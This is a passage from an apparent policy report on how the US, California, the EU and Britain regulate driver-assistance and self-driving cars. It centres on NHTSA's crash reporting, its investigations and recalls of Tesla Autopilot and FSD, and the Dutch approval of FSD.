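Some companies have promised to take responsibility when their systems are driving. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. When Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for slow highway traffic, it said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while engaged. A dispute could still arise over whether the car asked the driver to take over early enough. In 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking feature in China.

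Companies can afford these promises because they cover only narrow conditions. Under them, the company that can fix the software also pays for its mistakes. A robotaxi company such as Waymo is even less able to shift the blame, because it runs the cars itself and nobody is at the wheel.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is meant to spare victims a dispute over fault. If a car that can lawfully drive itself causes a crash while doing so, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Singh and Singh note that the insurer can limit its liability if the owner modified the car without permission or failed to install a required update. Britain's newer law would protect users from prosecution for how such a car drives. Neither law covers a Level 2 system like FSD.

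Tesla could voluntarily accept liability for FSD. At its claimed rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, customers driving 600 million miles a month would have about 113 major collisions. If each cost Tesla an average of $250,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, Tesla would pay about $28 million a month, compared with the roughly $87 million it collects from subscriptions.

That estimate leaves out minor collisions, lawsuits and punitive damages. Tesla would also be paying for crashes that drivers should have prevented, and drivers might watch less carefully if they knew Tesla would pay. If that made major collisions four times as common, the cost would exceed the subscription revenue. Tesla could limit this risk by accepting liability only when the cabin camera showed that the driver was watching the road. That narrower promise would still give Tesla a financial reason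 to fix the errors that attentive drivers can't catch in time.

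## United States: reporting, investigation and recall after release

NHTSA can make a company fix every car with the same fault, whereas a court can make it pay for a single crash. The agency usually gets involved only after those cars are on the road.

### Self-certification

American carmakers don't need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify for themselves that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and NHTSA can check compliance later. No federal standard specifies how well driver assistance must detect a traffic light or choose a lane, so Tesla had no such test to pass when it released FSD Beta in 2020.

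On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, its robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. It had told NHTSA that it had self-certified them as meeting all applicable standards. The same day, the agency opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how Tesla had reached that conclusion and how much it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. Tesla may well have been right, but nobody outside the company had checked its certification before the cars entered service.

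### From complaint to recall

A carmaker must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if they meet every standard. NHTSA learns of possible defects from owners' complaints, crash reports, news stories and petitions, such as the one about Tesla's robotaxis in school zones. Its Office of Defects Investigation can then open a preliminary evaluation and require the company to hand over data.

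If the evidence supports the concern, investigators upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper study that NHTSA must carry out before it can demand a recall (Reuters, 2022). If the agency finds a defect and the company refuses to act, a panel considers whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*). Tesla's recalls of Autopilot and FSD described below did not reach that stage because the company agreed to them, sometimes while disputing the agency's reasons.

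A company can fix a software defect under a recall by notifying owners and sending an over-the-air update, without a garage visit. NHTSA can later open a "recall query" to check whether the remedy worked.

### What the Standing General Order counts

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while driver assistance or automated driving is on, or within 30 seconds after it switches off. A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

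The new administration issued a third amendment to the order, which took effect on June 16, 2025. In early 2025, some people had expected it to repeal the order instead. The amended order keeps the basic structure but "significantly eases some of the reporting obligations", in the words of Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes of automated vehicles, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). A drop in reports after the amendment took effect could therefore result from the new rules rather than from safer driving.

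The order produces counts of crashes, not rates per mile, and the counts depend on how a company finds out about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, while most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. If two carmakers each had 1,000 crashes with driver assistance on, but one learned of 180 from its cars and the other learned of 50 from customers, the first would look 3.6 times as dangerous.

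Tesla is unaware of many crashes involving its cars. A car needs a cell signal and an undamaged antenna to report a crash, and the company mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device has deployed. Airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021, according to NHTSA's findings from its Autopilot investigation, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

A report also does not mean that the system caused the crash. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside 377 of them, including 15 of the 29 fatal crashes. In those 377, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. NHTSA also warns on its crash data page that companies have misclassified their own systems, reporting driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa.

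### Rolling stops and the 2023 FSD recall

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because FSD Beta had a feature designed to let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The owner had to have enabled the feature. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the other conditions, including good visibility, speed limits of 30 mph or less, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby.

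Many human drivers do the same, which is presumably why Tesla offered the feature. Elon Musk responded to the recall by writing that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022), and Tesla knew of no collisions. But the safeguard depended on the same software that drove the car, so if the software failed to detect a cyclist, the car could also fail to stop.

Tesla introduced rolling stops in October 2020. NHTSA discussed the feature with the company on January 10 and 19, 2022, and Tesla decided the next day to disable it. By then, the cars had been able to make rolling stops for 15 months. Anyone who had read a list of the software's functions before release could have objected to the feature.

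The next FSD recall covered 362,758 cars. On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about four behaviors and asked for a recall:

- Driving through some intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for a while
- Not staying stopped for long enough at some stop signs
- Responding poorly to changes in the speed limit
- Going straight on from a turn-only lane

Tesla agreed to the recall 13 days later "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. The company promised an update that would "improve" how the car handled these situations. The report set no target, such as a limit on how often the car could run a late yellow light, so it was hard for outsiders to judge whether the remedy had worked.

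### What investigators found about Autopilot

The Autopilot case took much longer. The NTSB had criticized NHTSA's "scant oversight" in 2020, after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2018. In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case in June 2022 and eventually examined all kinds of Autopilot crashes.

In 211 of the 956 crashes NHTSA reviewed, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with ten seconds or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

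At 70 mph, a driver who sees a stationary hazard five seconds ahead has room to stop. The car would cover about 156 meters in that time, while a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 101 meters. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all. In March 2023, for example, a Model Y in North Carolina hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver.

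The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, so the agency treated their inattention as evidence against the monitoring system as well as against the drivers.

Another group of drivers seems to have switched off Autopilot's steering without noticing. A firm enough tug on the wheel canceled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the tug. The design was awkward because drivers also had to nudge the wheel to show they were attentive.

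Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer briefly and then resumed. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with software that drivers could use in many places. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust. When it closed the case in April 2024, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

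These findings can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than driving by hand. Investigators studied crashes, so they didn't see the times when an attentive driver or Autopilot prevented one. But NHTSA didn't have to prove that Autopilot increased crashes overall, because a product that prevents some deaths can still have a defect that causes others.

### Whether the Autopilot recall worked

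On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but again disputed NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limits of the change |
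|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering by accident | An optional setting that makes the tug cancel the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving |
| People use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Drivers could still use it there |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as they turn it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive this was |
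| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The suspension was much like the one-week lockout that an expert proposed in the Key Largo lawsuit, and it probably helps with the most careless drivers. The optional setting is a weaker remedy, because drivers who don't know they might cancel the steering by accident have little reason to look for it in a menu.

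Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software: nine into something ahead, six after a loss of traction and five after an accidental override. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also sent out updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why those weren't part of the recall.

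Crashes appear to have become much less frequent after the recall, so the 20 later crashes don't prove that it failed. In about a year before the recall, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or roughly 17 a month. Twenty in four and a half months would be fewer than five a month. The comparison is uncertain because cars received the update gradually, some crash reports arrive late, and the count of 20 was preliminary. To measure the recall's effect, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

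Tesla's answers were originally due on July 1, 2024. On August 21, NHTSA granted more time for some of them, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024). The agency doesn't appear to have published a conclusion since.

### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility, after four reports under the Standing General Order. By March 2026, the investigation included nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA had upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering more than 3 million cars.

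FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it failed to recognize common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Drivers can usually see glare or fog, but they can't tell whether the software is still working properly in it, and smooth driving suggests that it is.

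Tesla began moving from cameras plus radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that Tesla started work on an improved warning system on June 28, 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also said that another technique, which it calls "direct photon counting", eliminates the effects of glare, but in March NHTSA didn't know which cars used it.

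On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the document argued for keeping radar or described a few cases in which radar had helped.

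NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away can miss the alert. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore alerts that sound too often.

The letter's safety questions cover Tesla's publicity. They include whether each of 15 listed statements is accurate and whether it implies more ability than the system has. One is Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sun. Another is a video he shared of a driver making espresso with FSD on, legs crossed away from the pedals. These questions are sensible because a driver who believes the car can handle fog has less reason to take over in it.

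Tesla also had to supply its monthly mileage since July 2024, split between FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA could use these figures to begin calculating crash rates that outsiders can't calculate.

The fine for failing to answer is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. Tesla collects roughly $2.9 million a day from FSD subscriptions, so a day's fine for one violation is about 1% of that. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum. NHTSA can also ask for a court order, which would be a more serious threat. The answers were due on August 12, 2026, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced an outcome.

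### When an unexpected maneuver forestalls supervision

Carmakers can argue in any of these cases that the driver should have been watching. NHTSA is testing how far that defense holds in the inquiry it opened in October 2025 into FSD's traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection against a red light.

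The agency still holds the driver responsible, but it asks whether some maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision" when FSD performs them unexpectedly. The car may act so suddenly that even an attentive driver can't prevent harm.

Suppose a car using FSD swerves over the center line of a two-lane road when an oncoming car is 60 meters away, with both traveling at 40 mph. They will meet in about 1.7 seconds. If the driver responds in 1.14 seconds, the average that Liang and colleagues calculated from manufacturers' reports, about half a second remains to steer back, which is probably too little for most people. A driver who had seen the planned swerve on the screen two seconds earlier would have a much better chance, so NHTSA is also examining whether FSD shows or announces what it is about to do.

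This differs from the agency's reasoning about Autopilot, which was that most drivers had time to respond but weren't watching, so better monitoring could have helped. If a maneuver leaves the driver too little time to respond, stricter monitoring won't help, and the company has to fix the maneuver or warn the driver earlier. Blaming the driver would also be much harder.

NHTSA hasn't established that this is what happened. Many of the reports are owners' complaints, and a driver who was looking at a phone has a reason to say the car gave no warning. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) therefore asked Tesla to provide a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and to say whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and 4 media reports.

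Eleven of these reports allege that a car misused a lane at an intersection, for instance by going straight from a turn-only lane. The 2023 recall covered this behavior, among others. Tesla has since replaced most of FSD's driving software, so this could be a new fault with the same symptom. Correcting one version of the software through a recall doesn't guarantee that the mistake won't recur in a later version.

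### Unexpected braking

NHTSA closed one large Tesla investigation without a recall. From late 2021, owners complained that their cars braked hard on open highways for no visible reason, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within three seconds. The agency opened the investigation in February 2022, covering 695,000 cars. It and Tesla eventually received reports about roughly 25,900 of them, almost 4%.

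NHTSA closed its case on unexpected braking in Tesla cars with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated June 29, 2026, and announced the decision in July. It had found no collisions, and the cars had not left their lanes or stopped. Tesla had also sent out two updates in February and March 2022. Owners reported only 19 incidents in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case doesn't mean there was no defect.

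Tens of thousands of braking reports without a crash led to no recall, while nine crashes in the visibility case, one of them fatal, led to a deeper investigation. Giving priority to the more severe case seems right, though the braking must have frightened many people, and a driver following too closely could have hit one of these cars.

The two problems may also be connected. Tesla's data on unexpected braking partly matched its move from radar to cameras. Setting the software to require stronger evidence before it reacts can stop a car from braking for shadows, but the car may then react too late to a real truck in the glare. In its July request, NHTSA asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and what trade-offs it made.

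### Late, redacted and missing reports

Regulators depend heavily on Tesla to tell them about crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA said that Tesla had filed many reports "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Stempel. NHTSA's reporting order generally required reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA opened an audit and followed up that October with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

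The fatal crash in the visibility case happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later. The deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash, so the delay alone doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rule. But if the report prompted Tesla's work on better warnings, as the timing suggests, an earlier report might have led to an earlier fix.

Tesla told investigators that it could not consistently identify FSD crashes because of limits in its data and in how it labeled events. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so there may have been more than the nine known visibility crashes.

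The public gets less information than the agency does because companies can claim that parts of what they submit are confidential business information and provide a redacted copy for publication. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a crash on Route 55 that killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the company had redacted details. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem with other federal records.

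Readers can't tell from the word "engaged" whether the software steered across the median or whether the driver overrode it, as happened in Katy. Tesla may have trade secrets to protect in its detailed logs, but it could publish which system was on, which version it was running and whether the driver was steering or pressing a pedal. Those facts would sometimes show that the software was not at fault.

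### Whether fast updates make up for late action

Tesla made the rolling-stop and FSD Beta recalls without knowing of any injuries, so the critics' objection that this system waits for people to get hurt isn't quite fair. But both recalls came after customers had been using the faulty software on public roads.

Defenders reply that checking features before release matters less because remote updates can fix them so quickly. They have good evidence that the fixes are fast. Tesla's first quarterly report, filed less than five months after the Autopilot recall, showed that 1.82 million cars, or 90% of those recalled, had received the remedy. The share had reached almost 99% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Software updates also helped end an NHTSA investigation into "Actually Smart Summon", which lets owners move a parked car with a phone app.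 The agency had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

Sending the software is only the last step, though. Someone first has to notice the problem and decide that it needs fixing.

| Case | NHTSA raised or opened it | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stops | January 2022 | Recall | 10 days |
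| FSD Beta's traffic violations | January 2023 | Recall | 13 days |
| Autopilot misuse | August 2021 | Recall | 28 months |
| Unexpected braking | February 2022 | Closed without a recall | 52 months |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis | 17 months to the upgrade |

Cases moved quickly when the behavior was obviously illegal, and slowly when investigators had to collect crash data and work out what drivers could have done. In about a year up to August 2023, during its engineering analysis of Autopilot, NHTSA counted 68 more crashes in which a car hit something ahead, four of them fatal. Faster installation couldn't have prevented those crashes because there was no agreed remedy to install yet.

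Tesla can update its software without waiting for a recall, and it changed its braking software within weeks of NHTSA opening that case. Such fixes protect people sooner, but a company that makes them outside a recall doesn't have to tell owners about a safety defect or report how many cars have received the fix. NHTSA therefore keeps asking Tesla to justify treating an update as routine.

A quick fix may also be inadequate, and doubts about remedies extend beyond Tesla's Autopilot recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the company's software fix for passing stopped school buses, according to a news summary published with CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*. Updates can also remove safeguards just as quickly as they add them, as when Tesla removed the chime.

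The best use of remote updates might be to limit a feature while investigators work. If crashes suggest that FSD can't handle thick fog, Tesla could block it in those conditions and lift the restriction once the evidence improves. Some drivers would be annoyed, and others might lose a system that was helping them. But Tesla could lift a mistaken restriction overnight, so it would do far less harm than a mistaken recall of physical parts.

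Quick fixes after release help most with faults that nobody could have predicted, such as the red-light errors at one intersection in Joppa. They are a much weaker excuse for releasing a feature like rolling stops, which Tesla designed and could have asked about first.

### Federal rules and bills

Federal policy has been moving toward easier deployment of driverless vehicles. In April 2025, the Department of Transportation announced a framework with three aims: safe operation on public roads, fewer unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment (Sedgwick, 2025). The department also amended the crash-reporting order and opened an exemption program to American-made automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework*. The program, previously limited to foreign-made vehicles, is for those that lack parts only a human driver needs, such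 as windshield wipers.

That could remove some pointless requirements, but it does nothing about driver assistance that a customer has to supervise. Bills in Congress have tended to leave the same gap. The SELF DRIVE Act, which passed the House in 2017 but never passed the Senate, dealt with vehicles that perform the whole driving task, so it wouldn't have covered a Level 2 system like FSD. Senators Markey and Blumenthal's request that companies publish their mileage and methods would be more useful, since it would apply to Tesla's safety claims about customers' cars.

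For now, the Standing General Order remains the main federal source of information on crashes in those cars. In 2026, NHTSA sought to extend the order's reporting requirements in a Department of Transportation filing. The order revealed seven of the nine crashes in the visibility case and 11 of the 14 in the original traffic-violation file. Without it, investigators would have had only the three crashes reported by owners in the traffic case, and might never have opened the visibility case.

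## Approval before release: California, Europe, Britain and China

NHTSA has to find a defect before it can force a recall, so a feature stays on the road while the evidence is unclear, and some dangerous software reaches the public. If a company needs permission before release, the feature stays off the road until the evidence is clear, which holds back some software that would have prevented crashes.

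The four schemes differ most in how they treat software that a customer has to supervise. California requires no permit for it, while the European Union and China regulate it before sale. Britain's new law covers only vehicles that drive themselves and leaves driver assistance to ordinary type approval.

| | California | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Testing or running Level 3 to 5 vehicles | Car models, including their driver assistance | Self-driving vehicles, with driver assistance under type approval | Car models, with added controls on driver assistance |
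| Evidence | Test miles at each stage and a safety case | Company documents, track and road tests, later monitoring | Proof that the vehicle drives safely and legally with nobody monitoring it | Tests and company documents, with a Level 2 standard planned for 2027 |
| Who may test | Trained drivers working for the company, then driverless cars | The company and the authority, before approval | Safety drivers, in the car or remote | The company, not large groups of customers |
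| Advertising | No names implying that driver assistance is autonomous | Companies should avoid terms that national authorities find misleading | Misleading marketing is a crime | No "autonomous driving" or similar terms for driver assistance |
| Updates | Major changes to permitted vehicles need approval | Changes to approved features go back to the authority | The company must keep the vehicle safe and legal | Companies must clear updates with the government, and defect fixes count as recalls |

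### California's permits

In California, a company must test its automated vehicles with a trained safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply to the DMV for commercial deployment. The state revised these rules in April 2026. As the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains, a company must now complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case for its hardware, software and operations.

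The 50,000-mile requirement is modest, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day would meet it in 50 days. By the formula for rare events, driving that far without a crash rules out only crash rates above one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles, so most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

The DMV can now also restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or the weather conditions it operates in. Previously, it might have had to choose between a warning and a suspension like Cruise's. Fleets must leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Police can now send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

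Companies must report their mileage, hard braking and stuck vehicles. If the department publishes those figures, outsiders will be able to calculate crash rates, which they couldn't do for Cruise.

The rules also opened the state to automated trucks. Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

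None of this applies to FSD in a customer's car, because California law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring the car, and Tesla tells its customers to monitor the car.

Uber made a similar argument in December 2016, when it put self-driving test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It said the cars weren't autonomous because they needed a person to monitor them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, which required no such permit. Fifteen months later, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. A California permit might not have prevented her death, since the state didn't test the software.

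The DMV has let Tesla's customers use FSD without permits since 2020. Tesla's case differs from Uber's, because Uber was testing prototypes with paid drivers it openly planned to remove, while Tesla told the state that its city-streets feature would stay at Level 2. But it is odd that a company with ten trained safety drivers needs a permit and must report its mileage, while one whose customers do much the same job in hundreds of thousands of cars needs no permit for them.

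Tesla has had a permit to test with safety drivers since the 2010s, but by late 2024 it had reported only 562 miles of such testing, none of it after 2019. That is about 1% of the mileage a single test phase now requires.

Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, a requirement the DMV's revision leaves unchanged, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). 洗车日's *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (2026) reports that Tesla holds none of the commission's autonomous permits. Its Bay Area service has a person at the wheel and runs on the kind of charter license that limousine companies use. To operate without that person, Tesla would have to go through the approval stages it has so far avoided.

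### What Europe asks of a supervised system

In Europe, driver assistance needs approval too. The main rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect that September. It covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems".

The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop itself. Manufacturers must also design the system to discourage activities that wouldn't be allowed while driving by hand. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with Musk's plan to let FSD users text.

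The rule's drafters warned of the automation conundrum and acknowledged that current monitoring is "not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The drivers who crashed in Volvo's experiment could have complied with the rule.

The regulation's requirements depend on whether the driver or the system starts a maneuver. If the driver asks for a lane change, the system only assists and doesn't have to ensure that the change is legal. If the system starts the maneuver, the manufacturer must design it to follow national traffic rules. The drafters accepted that systems might not fully manage this across so many countries, and relied on the driver's involvement to make up for it.

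Governments have since loosened the limits on such maneuvers. An amendment drafted in December 2024 and later adopted provided for systems that start maneuvers themselves or skip some requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024). In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a wider version. It would let systems start maneuvers while the driver's hands are off the wheel on motorways, but require hands on the wheel everywhere else, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Norway's delegate worried that this brought driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

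The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that campaigns for safer roads, argues that the new rules leave the human "100% legally responsible" for a car that does more and more of the driving. Research on vigilance supports this objection well, though a driver who must keep both hands on the wheel in town should be quicker to take over.

Regulation 171 also defines a serious crash better than Tesla does. It counts any collision in which the system is on and someone needs medical help, so it includes the pedestrian injuries that Tesla's definition can miss. "On" includes standby, so a driver's last-second takeover doesn't necessarily remove the crash from the record.

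### The Dutch approval of FSD

FSD goes beyond these rules because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities while the car chooses its own maneuvers. Tesla therefore needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers technology that existing rules don't fit. One country can provisionally approve such a system on its own territory if the system offers an equivalent level of safety. Other countries may accept that approval, and then all the member states vote.

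The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD (Supervised) provisional approval on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of examination. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, testing took more than 3,000 hours and included over 1,000 of the authority's own test runs. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics, which compared test vehicles using FSD with the newest Teslas without it.

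This comparison is fairer than Tesla's public one with the average American car, because the cars are similar in age. But the people supervising the test vehicles were not customers, and were presumably more alert than an owner driving home from work.

In April RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe". The June claim is easier to support. Neither claim compares FSD with driving without assistance. RDW hasn't published the figures behind these claims because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information in confidence.

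By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) with FSD "without any relevant incidents". At the rate Tesla reports for FSD in North America, they would have had about three major collisions, and the chance of having none would be about 6%. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so a clean record is possible. But RDW didn't define "relevant", and if the word excludes crashes that others caused, the result is less impressive.

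The authority also cautions that the American and European versions of FSD use different software and aren't comparable, so faults that NHTSA finds may not exist in European cars. By the same reasoning, Tesla's billions of American miles can't establish that the European version is safe.

Before the approval, Tesla publicly pressed for a quick decision by repeatedly posting a date on which it expected to be approved. RDW normally doesn't comment on applications, but it felt it had to respond.

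### The other member states and the EU vote

Lithuania and Estonia accepted the Dutch approval early (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*). Finland's transport agency decided to do its own assessment of the system for Finnish conditions (Traficom 2026). By December, twelve countries had accepted the Dutch approval, most recently Italy (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

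France and Germany insisted on changes before they would agree. The version RDW approved in April let drivers set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that allows 75 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 52 meters to stop from that speed, compared with 32 meters from 55 km/h.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a cut in the speed margin to 10% in November. The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla also made the attention warnings come earlier and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. In Europe, FSD is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving", and RDW says that name will appear on the car's display and in the manual.

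Tesla made these substantial concessions without anyone proving a defect. NHTSA has spent years seeking weaker changes to Autopilot. The member states could get more than NHTSA because Tesla needed their votes.

The EU vote is due on December 15, 2026. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of that population, so Tesla could hardly win without them. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). France did the same on December 4, but asked for closer monitoring of the rollout and prompt attention to feedback from French drivers (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

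If the vote fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months. If it succeeds, customers will still supervise the software and help Tesla improve it, with European approval as an outside check.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene. FSD (Supervised) requires a driver to do that monitoring, so it counts as driver assistance however well it drives.

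The British government's safety principles must hold self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful driver and aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. Each authorized vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator.

The Act's biggest change for the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge", is protection from prosecution. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user hasn't committed an offense. Users still have to be fit to drive, keep the car insured and take over within the time allowed when the car prompts them. Once that time runs out, they are responsible for the driving again.

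Under these rules, drivers can't be blamed for an automated system's failure merely because they were sitting at the wheel. Companies can no longer sell a car as self-driving and then blame its owner for failing to watch it.

The Act also creates two marketing offenses. The first is marketing an unauthorized vehicle with terms that the government restricts. In 2025, the government consulted on which terms to restrict. The second is any marketing likely to make people think a vehicle can legally drive itself without monitoring when it can't. A company could commit the second offense without using a restricted term, for instance with a video of a driver making espresso.

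The law also addresses the problem that Cruise exposed by making it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold what the law requires them to provide. The crime is more serious if the vehicle then kills or badly injures someone. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong without assigning blame.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government aimed to have it fully working in the second half of 2027. In 2025 the government brought forward a permit scheme for small commercial passenger services, with pilots planned from spring 2026. Most of the Act remains untested, and until the full scheme is running, Britain will have no enforcement record to compare with California's or China's.

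### China after the Xiaomi crash

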